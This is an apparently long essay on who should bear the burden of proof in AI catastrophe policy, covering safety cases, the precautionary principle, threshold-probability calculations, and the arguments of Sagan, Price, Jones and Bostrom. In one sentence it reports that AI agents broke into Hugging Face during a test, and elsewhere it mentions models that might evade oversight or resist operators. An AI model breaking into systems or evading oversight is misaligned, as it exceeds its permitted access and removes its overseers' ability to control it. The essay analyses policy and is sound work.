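Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict. A jury that is 70 per cent sure of guilt can't partly convict, so the law sets a threshold and specifies what happens if it isn't met. Two people discussing AI don't need a verdict, so each can believe a claim to whatever degree the evidence supports. In 2007, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford questioned whether the legal burden should be carried over into ordinary argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) responds that lawyers' long experience with burdens of proof is still a useful guide to everyday disputes, despite some differences between the two.

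Like a court, governments and companies must decide whether to let the next AI system go ahead before anyone has proved anything. Their default rule, like an acquittal, needn't match what anyone believes. Dare and Kingsbury describe a New Zealand court that dismissed a charge of possessing marijuana because the search was illegal, although the police had found the drug in the defendant's pocket. The court was protecting people from unlawful searches rather than determining whether the defendant had the drug.

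They make the same point with a ladder. A handyman has come to clear Dare's gutters, but his own ladder is too short, so Dare offers his. The handyman may reasonably ask for an assurance that it is safe. On the debating rule, Dare has the burden because he said that the ladder was safe. Dare and Kingsbury think he has it because both men care more about avoiding a fall than about learning the truth about the ladder. I think they are right, because the handyman could refuse to climb even if Dare had said nothing. (The philosopher Huw Price also links the burden of proof to the cost of being wrong.)

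Even the ulcer case looks different when the question is what to prescribe. The existing drugs were safe and healed about 95 per cent of patients within weeks, while the first antibiotics had unpleasant side effects. A doctor in 1985 could reasonably have kept prescribing the old drugs while thinking that the bacterial theory was probably true.

Institutions assign the burden in very different ways:

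| Setting | Who must supply the proof | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | The prosecution | The court acquits |
| New medicine | The manufacturer | The regulator keeps it off the market |
| Ordinary consumer product | The regulator | The product stays on sale |
| Income tax | The taxpayer | The tax office's own assessment stands |
| Sale of a used car | The buyer | The buyer takes the risk |

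In the United States, the burden of proof for new medicines has shifted to the manufacturer. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent that it had not tested, and more than a hundred people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Because of that requirement, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, could hold up the sedative thalidomide in 1960 by finding the company's evidence inadequate, without having to prove the drug harmful. In countries that allowed thalidomide, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

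A kettle manufacturer, by contrast, can sell a new model in America without federal approval, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission must find that a kettle poses an unreasonable risk before banning it. This works tolerably well for kettles, but when the burden of proof is on the regulator, it can be hard to meet even if the harm is well known. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban two years later. The judges accepted that asbestos was toxic, but said the agency had not shown that a less burdensome measure would be inadequate.

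Dare and Kingsbury describe tax and used-car sales as exceptions, where an uneven burden of proof helps people discover the truth. The taxpayer has the burden because she has the records. A used-car seller also knows more than the buyer, but he has a reason to hide what he knows, so the rule puts the burden on the buyer, who has a reason to look.

AI combines these two problems. Its developers have the records and a reason to play down their contents. Yampolskiy compares the developers with the tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. His comparison is a good reason to make AI developers produce the evidence and have somebody else judge it, though it doesn't show that they are lying. That reason applies whatever the probability of catastrophe and whoever made the first claim.

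### Making developers show that AI is safe

Yampolskiy goes further and says that AI developers, like the manufacturers of any product, must show that their product will be safe whatever it can do, whatever it learns, and wherever and however long people use it. Manufacturers of other products don't have to show this much, as the kettle example illustrates. He admits that nobody can meet this standard, which he compares to proving that a pit bull is safe with everyone, and says the best we can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". But a system with a 1 per cent chance of behaving safely would meet that weaker standard, so a usable one has to lie somewhere between the two.

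In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories reverse steps (5) and (6), since under their rule development stops unless someone establishes that it is safe. If researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is controllable without building something close to it, the ban might never end. Its supporters find that acceptable, but a critic will reply that the ban's condition would then be impossible to meet.

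Other supporters of this position appeal to the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that it has become a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life therefore obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They concede that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. They say that most experts who warn of extinction consider it too uncertain to dismiss, rather than probable. Under the principle, a government can't use scientific uncertainty to justify doing nothing, but it must still decide which measures to take and how strict to make them.

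Engineers have more practical experience of demonstrating safety. Navaie notes that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Test flights alone cannot show that an aircraft meets this target. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. Meeting the target would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers rely instead on knowing how each part fails and what happens when it does.

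The same calculation applies to AI. A system that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or as many as 3,000 failures a day if people use it a million times a day. Even this assumes that ordinary use resembles the tests. Navaie doesn't propose the aviation figure as a target for AI, because AI has no comparable failure records and people can use it in an unlimited number of ways. He compares safety research with clinical trials, which can't cover every kind of patient but still make claims about a treatment easier to check.

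He also wants researchers to scrutinise every claim of safety as though it were false. This is sound advice for someone deciding whether to permit a system. But someone estimating how dangerous the system is should scrutinise claims of danger just as closely, or her estimate will be too high.

### Safety cases

Engineers meet this burden by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must identify each hazard, explain what they have done about it and give evidence that this is enough.

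*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the companies that build the most advanced models. They should be able to explain why developing a system, as well as releasing it, does not pose an unacceptable risk. This standard is more reasonable than Yampolskiy's, although somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The people who prepared its safety case had the burden of proving that the aircraft was safe. The official review found that they had assumed it was, because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and that they had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. An AI company that has released a dozen models without disaster could easily make the same mistake.

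OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviours emerge as models become more capable. The proposal covers training, whereas most earlier rules began at release. It came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal would be enough, but thinks that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where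 it is.

### Making those who would restrict AI show harm

Defenders of "permissionless innovation" put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who wrote a book with that title, argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with other problems as they arise. Marc Andreessen likewise argues in his 2023 essay that AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can. In a manifesto that October, he listed the precautionary principle among his enemies, saying it would have stopped nearly all progress since people first used fire.

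Thierer's rule has a good record with inventions whose faults show up early and do limited damage. But it depends on people being able to deal with problems as they arise, and the claim about AI catastrophe is that they might not be able to. Thierer makes an exception for serious harm, so his rule doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves open how strong a case against an invention must be to count as compelling.

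In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a better reason for putting the burden on those who want restrictions. They argue that governments should explain the probabilities they act on because a liberal democracy has no business restricting what its citizens do on the strength of a disputed belief that a sensible person could refuse to share. Their example is a ban on releasing models openly, which would definitely disadvantage many people and companies to prevent a speculative harm. They conclude that the "burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", so people who want restrictions must also answer the charge that their estimates are inflated.

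This is an attractive rule about coercion. But Narayanan and Kapoor also use the asymmetry to justify leaving out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, which they find less persuasive and call beyond the scope of their essay. That is reasonable for someone checking one side's argument for a policy, but someone estimating the size of the risk will get the wrong answer if she considers errors in only one direction.

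The liberal principle also protects people other than developers. A company that builds a system that might kill its neighbours is acting on its own controversial belief that the system is safe, which reasonable people also reject. The handyman could decline to climb Dare's ladder without proving it was dangerous, but people who don't want to be exposed to superintelligence have no way to decline. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that liberal states don't ban activities merely because someone fears them, or they would have to ban nearly everything. The fear therefore needs some support before it can justify a restriction. How much support it needs depends on how harmful it would be to restrict a safe system or allow a dangerous one, and neither principle settles that.

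### How much evidence policy should wait for

Researchers have had a similar dispute about the phrase "evidence-based AI policy". In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and other American academics argued that scientists understand the risks of AI too poorly to agree on what to do, so governments should fund research into those risks, make companies disclose more and set up ways to detect harm early. They also suggested working out in advance which findings would call for which policies. That would answer the complaint that critics keep changing their standard of proof.

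Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof for regulation leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk. They argue that this happens because researchers study what is easy to measure and AI companies control much of the information. For decades, tobacco and oil companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues therefore recommend that governments adopt rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register advanced models, let outsiders audit them and report incidents, without waiting for proof of harm.

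The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both want governments to make companies disclose more. They still disagree about whether governments may restrict AI while the evidence is coming in. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced that choice in September 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm before training their largest models. He objected that it was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. According to an official summary quoted by Druzin and colleagues, the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Nobody could have observed such models, so requiring observations of them before regulating in effect means waiting until they exist.

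### Law and company policy in late 2026

California passed a milder law in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require them to get permission to train or release a model, or to persuade an official that the model is safe.

The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists loss of control among those risks and asks companies to explain to regulators why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. This resembles a safety case, but unlike a drug manufacturer, the company doesn't have to wait for approval, so it is up to regulators to act if they think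 a model is too dangerous.

Both laws apply mainly to models that companies release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the new requirements. According to the framework, OpenAI's risk assessments under the two laws cover models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might evade human oversight. Decisions about the largest training runs are therefore still mostly left to the developer.

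Company policy has moved further than the law. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) records that Anthropic's plans for more dangerous models already included an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company has introduced safety cases, demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before public release.

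On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents keeping people in control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. It cited the disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, because a company that accepts the burden alone loses ground to rivals that don't.

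OpenAI, one of the leading developers, now says that developers should have the burden of proof, which is the opposite of step (5). It has not said who should judge whether they have met it, how anyone would enforce the limits, or what part governments would play. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI also suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and published its own models' results. Those figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders can't check them.

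## How unequal stakes change the evidence needed

According to step (6), nobody need do anything about AI catastrophe until someone proves it, however large the possible loss. Carl Sagan and the philosopher Huw Price both thought the size of the loss matters, but they seem to disagree about whether a prediction of human extinction needs more evidence than a prediction of a bad harvest, or less. Sagan began *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. Price wrote in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, "the more improbable it needs to be, before we can safely ignore it".

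### Sagan's warning about nuclear winter

Sagan was writing in *Foreign Affairs* about nuclear winter. He and four colleagues had calculated that smoke and dust from a large nuclear war would block sunlight for months, and that temperatures inland in the Northern Hemisphere might fall by 30 or 40°C. He complained that some policymakers dismissed talk of extinction as "unproved and unlikely" and thought it unwise to frighten the public. Critics of AI catastrophe claims now make similar objections.

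Sagan tried to meet his own high standard of evidence when he warned of nuclear winter. His team modelled several dozen kinds of nuclear war, almost 100 scientists discussed the results at a conference, and half a dozen calculations by other researchers agreed with the team's results. But he wrote that no experiment could settle the matter, "at least not more than once", because the experiment would be a nuclear war.

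Sagan opens his article by demanding stronger evidence, but he ends up agreeing with Price, because he didn't think governments should wait for proof. He estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, some 500 trillion people would be born, so extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. He admitted that nobody could know the worst would happen, but thought it "wise to contemplate the worst, especially when its probability is not extremely small". He urged the superpowers to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of what they had.

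The findings have a mixed record. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in the same magazine that three-dimensional models gave much milder cooling, and they thought extinction extremely improbable. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming in South Asia, but the smoke never rose high enough. Since 2007, Alan Robock and others have again found, using modern climate models, that a full-scale war would cause years of severe cooling. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia estimated that the resulting famine could kill more than five billion people. Researchers still dispute how much soot burning cities would produce. Extinction looks less likely than it did to Sagan in 1983, but the danger he described remains.

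### The threshold probability

Taking a danger seriously can mean believing in it or acting on it. The stakes matter to how we act, but they have no bearing on belief. Crocodiles in the river below a rope bridge don't make the bridge any more likely to break, but they are a good reason to look for another way across.

People can make a mistake about a danger by acting against one that isn't real (a false alarm) or by failing to act against one that is (a missed warning). The worse a missed warning would be than a false alarm, the more false alarms we should put up with.

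Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the danger, and the catastrophe would mean a loss of *L*. If the catastrophe has a probability *p*, the average loss without the precaution is *pL*. With the precaution, the average loss falls to (1 − *r*)*pL*, but we also pay *C*. The precaution is worth taking if *C* is less than *rpL*, which is the same as:

> *p* > *C*/(*rL*)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. A given precaution is worth taking if the probability of the danger is above this threshold. If the harm from the catastrophe would be 1,000 times the cost of the precaution, and the precaution removes a tenth of the danger, the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1 per cent.

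| Case | *C* | *L* | *r* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| The catastrophe is ten times as bad | 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| The precaution costs ten times as much | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Both of these | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1% |
| The precaution removes half the danger | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| The precaution removes a thousandth of it | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100% |

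A precaution that barely works isn't worth buying even against a certain catastrophe, and one that makes the danger worse is never worth buying.

The threshold also determines how much evidence we need before acting. Someone whose prior probability for AI catastrophe is 0.1 per cent needs a likelihood ratio of 999 to think it as likely as not, but only about 10 to reach the 1 per cent threshold. She can therefore have good reason to take the precaution while being 99 per cent sure she will never need it. This difference is missing from step (6), which requires the same proof for every precaution, whether it takes a few hours of paperwork or means giving up the whole AI industry.

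Separating belief from action removes most of the conflict between Sagan and Price. Price is right that a larger *L* lowers the threshold. Sagan's opening sentence is wrong if he meant that we should believe a claim less readily just because it would matter more, but it can be read in two better ways. First, people who predict an apocalypse often demand drastic measures, and if *C* grows as fast as *L*, the threshold doesn't change. Second, high stakes are a reason to gather more evidence before deciding, provided that waiting does little harm. A family might check a house's foundations before buying it but buy a kettle without looking inside, because they have more to lose from a mistake about the house in either direction, not because they are more sceptical about houses.

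### Whether the stakes belong in the estimate

Some philosophers think that the stakes should affect what scientists accept as well as what governments do. They call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", a term that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Richard Rudner made the best-known version of the argument in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough, and Rudner thought the answer must depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

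Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let whoever makes the decision weigh the consequences. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that values enter earlier, when scientists decide what to count as evidence. In research on the poison dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts every borderline case as a tumour will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms.

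AI researchers face similar choices, such as when they decide whether a model that disobeyed a confusing instruction was resisting its operators. Douglas is right that they can't avoid such choices. But if they choose the more dangerous interpretation in every doubtful case, and a government then applies a low threshold of evidence to their results, the same caution is counted twice. Sagan's article shows how easily this can happen. He estimated that winds would moderate the cooling by some 30 per cent, but left this correction out "to provide a small margin of safety". (He also left out an effect that would have made the cold last longer.) He told his readers, so they could allow for it. Without that disclosure, readers facing different stakes could not have adjusted the estimate.

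Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore better when researchers can manage it. Otherwise, they should say which way they leaned.

Douglas's examples of decisions are harder to dispute. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one could kill him. Criminal courts require strong evidence to convict, because they treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022) calls the general point the "Douglas Doctrine" and applies it to scientists who hastily dismiss unconventional claims about catastrophic risks. *Gatekeeping* (2026) draws the same lesson for people who decide which claims get a hearing, using cold fusion as its main example. A hearing usually takes little time or effort, so even a small probability that a claim is true can justify one.

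Price made that complaint about a 2023 editorial in *Nature* headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He says the editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss the danger as confidently as they did. The editors had a point, since attention given to one risk isn't available for another. Price answers that sensible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that what people decide about AI now may limit what they can do later. That is often true, but a government with one team of inspectors would still need some other way to decide what they should inspect first.

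### The shuttle engineers' warning

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied its booster rockets, had warned that the boosters' rubber seals might fail in cold weather. The evening before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first. But after one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, the managers overruled the engineers.

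NASA's management told the commission investigating the accident that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. Suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as a few days' delay, and that waiting for warmer weather would have removed the danger. The threshold for delaying the launch was then a risk of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the engineers' figure and a hundred times the managers'. So people who agreed about the stakes could still disagree about whether to launch if their estimates of the risk differed.

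The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*'s last launch, but that record could hardly show whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 per cent at the higher risk and nearly 100 per cent at the lower. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, two had been lost in 135 flights. An engineer who put the risk at 1 in 100 would have been right to object to the launch, even though she would have been 99 per cent sure that *Challenger* wouldn't explode.

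Critics of AI forecasts may say that the *Challenger* engineers had data about the seals, while estimates for AI are guesswork. Price replies that this is a difference of degree, and that decision-makers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. He admits, though, that the engineers were experts on the system that failed, and nobody has such expertise about a superintelligence.

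Price's proposed standard for AI is less convincing. Airlines make about 100,000 commercial flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten our species. But airlines can reach such a low risk and still fly. If the only way to reach it with AI were to give up advanced AI altogether, the acceptable risk would depend on what people lost by doing so.

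### What it would cost to hold AI back

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines that AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. He asks how high that risk can be before society should refuse AI.

The threshold formula applies here too. Refusing AI is a precaution that removes the whole danger, so *r* is 1. Refusal gives up the extra well-being that AI would have brought, and a catastrophe would take away all the well-being people would have had with AI.

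The answer depends on how much extra money benefits people who are already well off. One common assumption is that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich someone is. Another is that each doubling adds half as much as the last, so well-being approaches a ceiling. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times an average American's annual consumption, in line with American estimates of the value of life. If that person's present well-being is 6, the ceiling under the second assumption is 7.

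So even infinite wealth would lift well-being only from 6 to 7. If incomes would otherwise stand still, that gain is worth a risk of at most 1 in 7, or 14 per cent. Incomes would grow at 2 per cent a year anyway, however, which would in time deliver half the gain, so the highest acceptable risk is about 7 per cent. Jones gives these limits for different assumptions:

| What AI brings | Almost no ceiling | Ceiling of 7 | Ceiling of 6.5 |
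|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and half as many deaths each year | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The last row is much higher because the ceiling limits the value of extra money but not of longer lives. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model, and people would accept a considerable risk for that. Someone who accepts a ceiling and puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent should refuse an AI that only makes people richer but accept one that also doubles their lifespan.

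Caring more about the distant future can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. In one version, where Jones discounts future benefits very little, the acceptable risk falls if there is no medical progress but rises above 90 per cent if there is, because so many later people would also enjoy the longer lives. The higher figure depends partly on the assumption that lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

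Another calculation in the same paper shows how sensitive the results are to the assumed risk. If AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and well-being has no ceiling, the best choice is to run it for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, and there would be a 1 in 3 chance that everyone dies. At 2 per cent a year, the best choice is to switch it off at once. Jones calls both rates "completely made up". He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, though he notes that many would disagree. He leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

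Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, has since made the strongest case against long delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once gives them more expected years if:

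> (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The condition holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent, where *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, and those years were no better than present ones, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Developers can also wait, so Bostrom doesn't conclude that they should rush whatever the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and a year's safety research would reduce it. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left and the same chance of dying each year, which makes that chance 2.5 per cent. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 18 per cent. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population in a year, and at that rate a fall to 19.4 per cent would be enough. A short delay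 would therefore lose fewer lives than the model implies. For most of the starting risks he considers, the best delay is still a few years at most. He often favours moving quickly until developers have the capability, and then pausing briefly before they fully deploy it.

The calculation counts only people who are already alive. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom stressed that he had set aside the view that gives priority to preventing extinction, and that a final judgement must also consider other factors. That is a very large omission. A parent might refuse a 90 per cent chance that her children and everyone else will die, even if accepting it would raise her own life expectancy. The heart patient, by contrast, risks only his own life and chooses for himself. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's support for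 speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Even so, Bostrom has shown that anyone who wants a permanent ban must count the deaths that AI might have prevented.

Restrictions could also concentrate power. Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay that large AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and freely available models. He has a stake in the matter because he invests in such start-ups, but licences often do favour companies that can afford lawyers. A worldwide ban would need an authority able to inspect data centres everywhere, and people might find that authority hard to control or remove. This risk belongs in *C*. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it let a less careful developer take the lead, for instance, *r* would be negative.

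These costs differ enormously between precautions, so there is no single probability at which the world should "act on AI". With *L* still at 1,000, if requiring companies to report incidents costs 0.01 and removes 1 per cent of the danger, the threshold for that rule is 0.1 per cent. A ban that costs 200 and removes 80 per cent of the danger has a threshold of 25 per cent. The figures are invented, but many people could reasonably support the reporting rule and oppose the ban.

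### What prevention might be worth

In the later paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and starts from the coronavirus pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of those it threatened. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

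How much to spend on reducing the risk from AI depends as much on how well the spending works as on the size of the risk. Jones's main case assumes that AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within about ten years, and that no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, it is best to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of a life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

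Those were mostly cases with a low risk and ineffective spending, as the threshold formula predicts. In the main case, Jones's approximation implies that spending is not worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.3 per cent. Nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys, so his percentages are only as reliable as his guess about that. They do show that someone can care only about people now alive, think AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing them, and still want governments to spend far more on safety than they do.

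Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also defend this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They object to resting the case on the vast number of people who might live in future, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, which democratic governments can't impose. Counting Sagan's 500 trillion future people would justify such sacrifices, because even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 500 million lives.

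### Pascal's mugging

The formula seems to make us easy to exploit when someone can claim stakes as large as they like. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth a life of belief. An unarmed man asks you for $10 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a trillion people. If a life is valued at $10 million, the threshold for paying him is a one in a billion billion chance that he is telling the truth. If you think the chance is lower than that, he can threaten more people, and it seems that some number must be large enough to justify paying him.

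Critics can fairly say that if the same reasoning supports precautions against AI, it would support precautions against anything. Price replies that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people give for disaster are "very far from tiny".

Price's second reply is convincing if the critic accepts a figure like 5 per cent, since nobody calls it Pascal's mugging when a doctor recommends an operation to avoid a 5 per cent chance of death. But the reply won't persuade a critic who puts the risk at one in a million, because she disputes the estimates Price relies on. Appealing to expertise helps only a little, since people who know how to build AI have no record of forecasting catastrophes. Price's limit of 1 in 10 million also brings the problem back, because many far-fetched dangers might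 be more likely than that.

There are better answers to the mugger himself. He can name any number he likes, and a liar would name a large one too, so his threat is hardly evidence. If the probability that he is honest falls at least as fast as the number he names rises, a bigger threat gives you no more reason to pay. You can also imagine a second magician who will kill just as many people if you do pay. You have no reason to think one more likely than the other, so the two threats cancel out. And if there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be, as there is a limit to well-being in some of Jones's models, the mugger can't keep making his threat worse by naming larger numbers.

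The warning about AI differs from the mugger's threat because its supporters describe a mechanism, parts of which can be tested. The possibilities that a precaution would lower the risk or raise it don't automatically cancel out either, although they might if we had no idea which was more likely. So it is important for anyone who proposes a precaution to show that it would help.

A small risk can still be worth acting on. The chance of dying on a single car journey is around one in several million, but people fasten their seat belts because it takes two seconds. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss would be 8,000 deaths. At $10 million a life, removing the risk entirely would be worth $80 billion. That wouldn't justify stopping AI development, which could cost many trillions. So if only people now alive are counted, multiplying the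 probability by the stakes gives sensible results even for a very sceptical reader.

### How far to trust a tiny estimate

A critic who gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance must also consider whether her reasons for that figure are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, it means one in a billion if the report's argument is correct. To find the actual probability, we also have to allow for a flaw:

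> P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that catastrophe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure of roughly one in a billion.

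A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be an underestimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. High stakes don't prevent mistakes. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

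Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety study for an American collider put the risk of one such disaster below 2 in a billion a year. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent. The study also relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions, without allowing for the fact that nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected argument gave an even lower risk.

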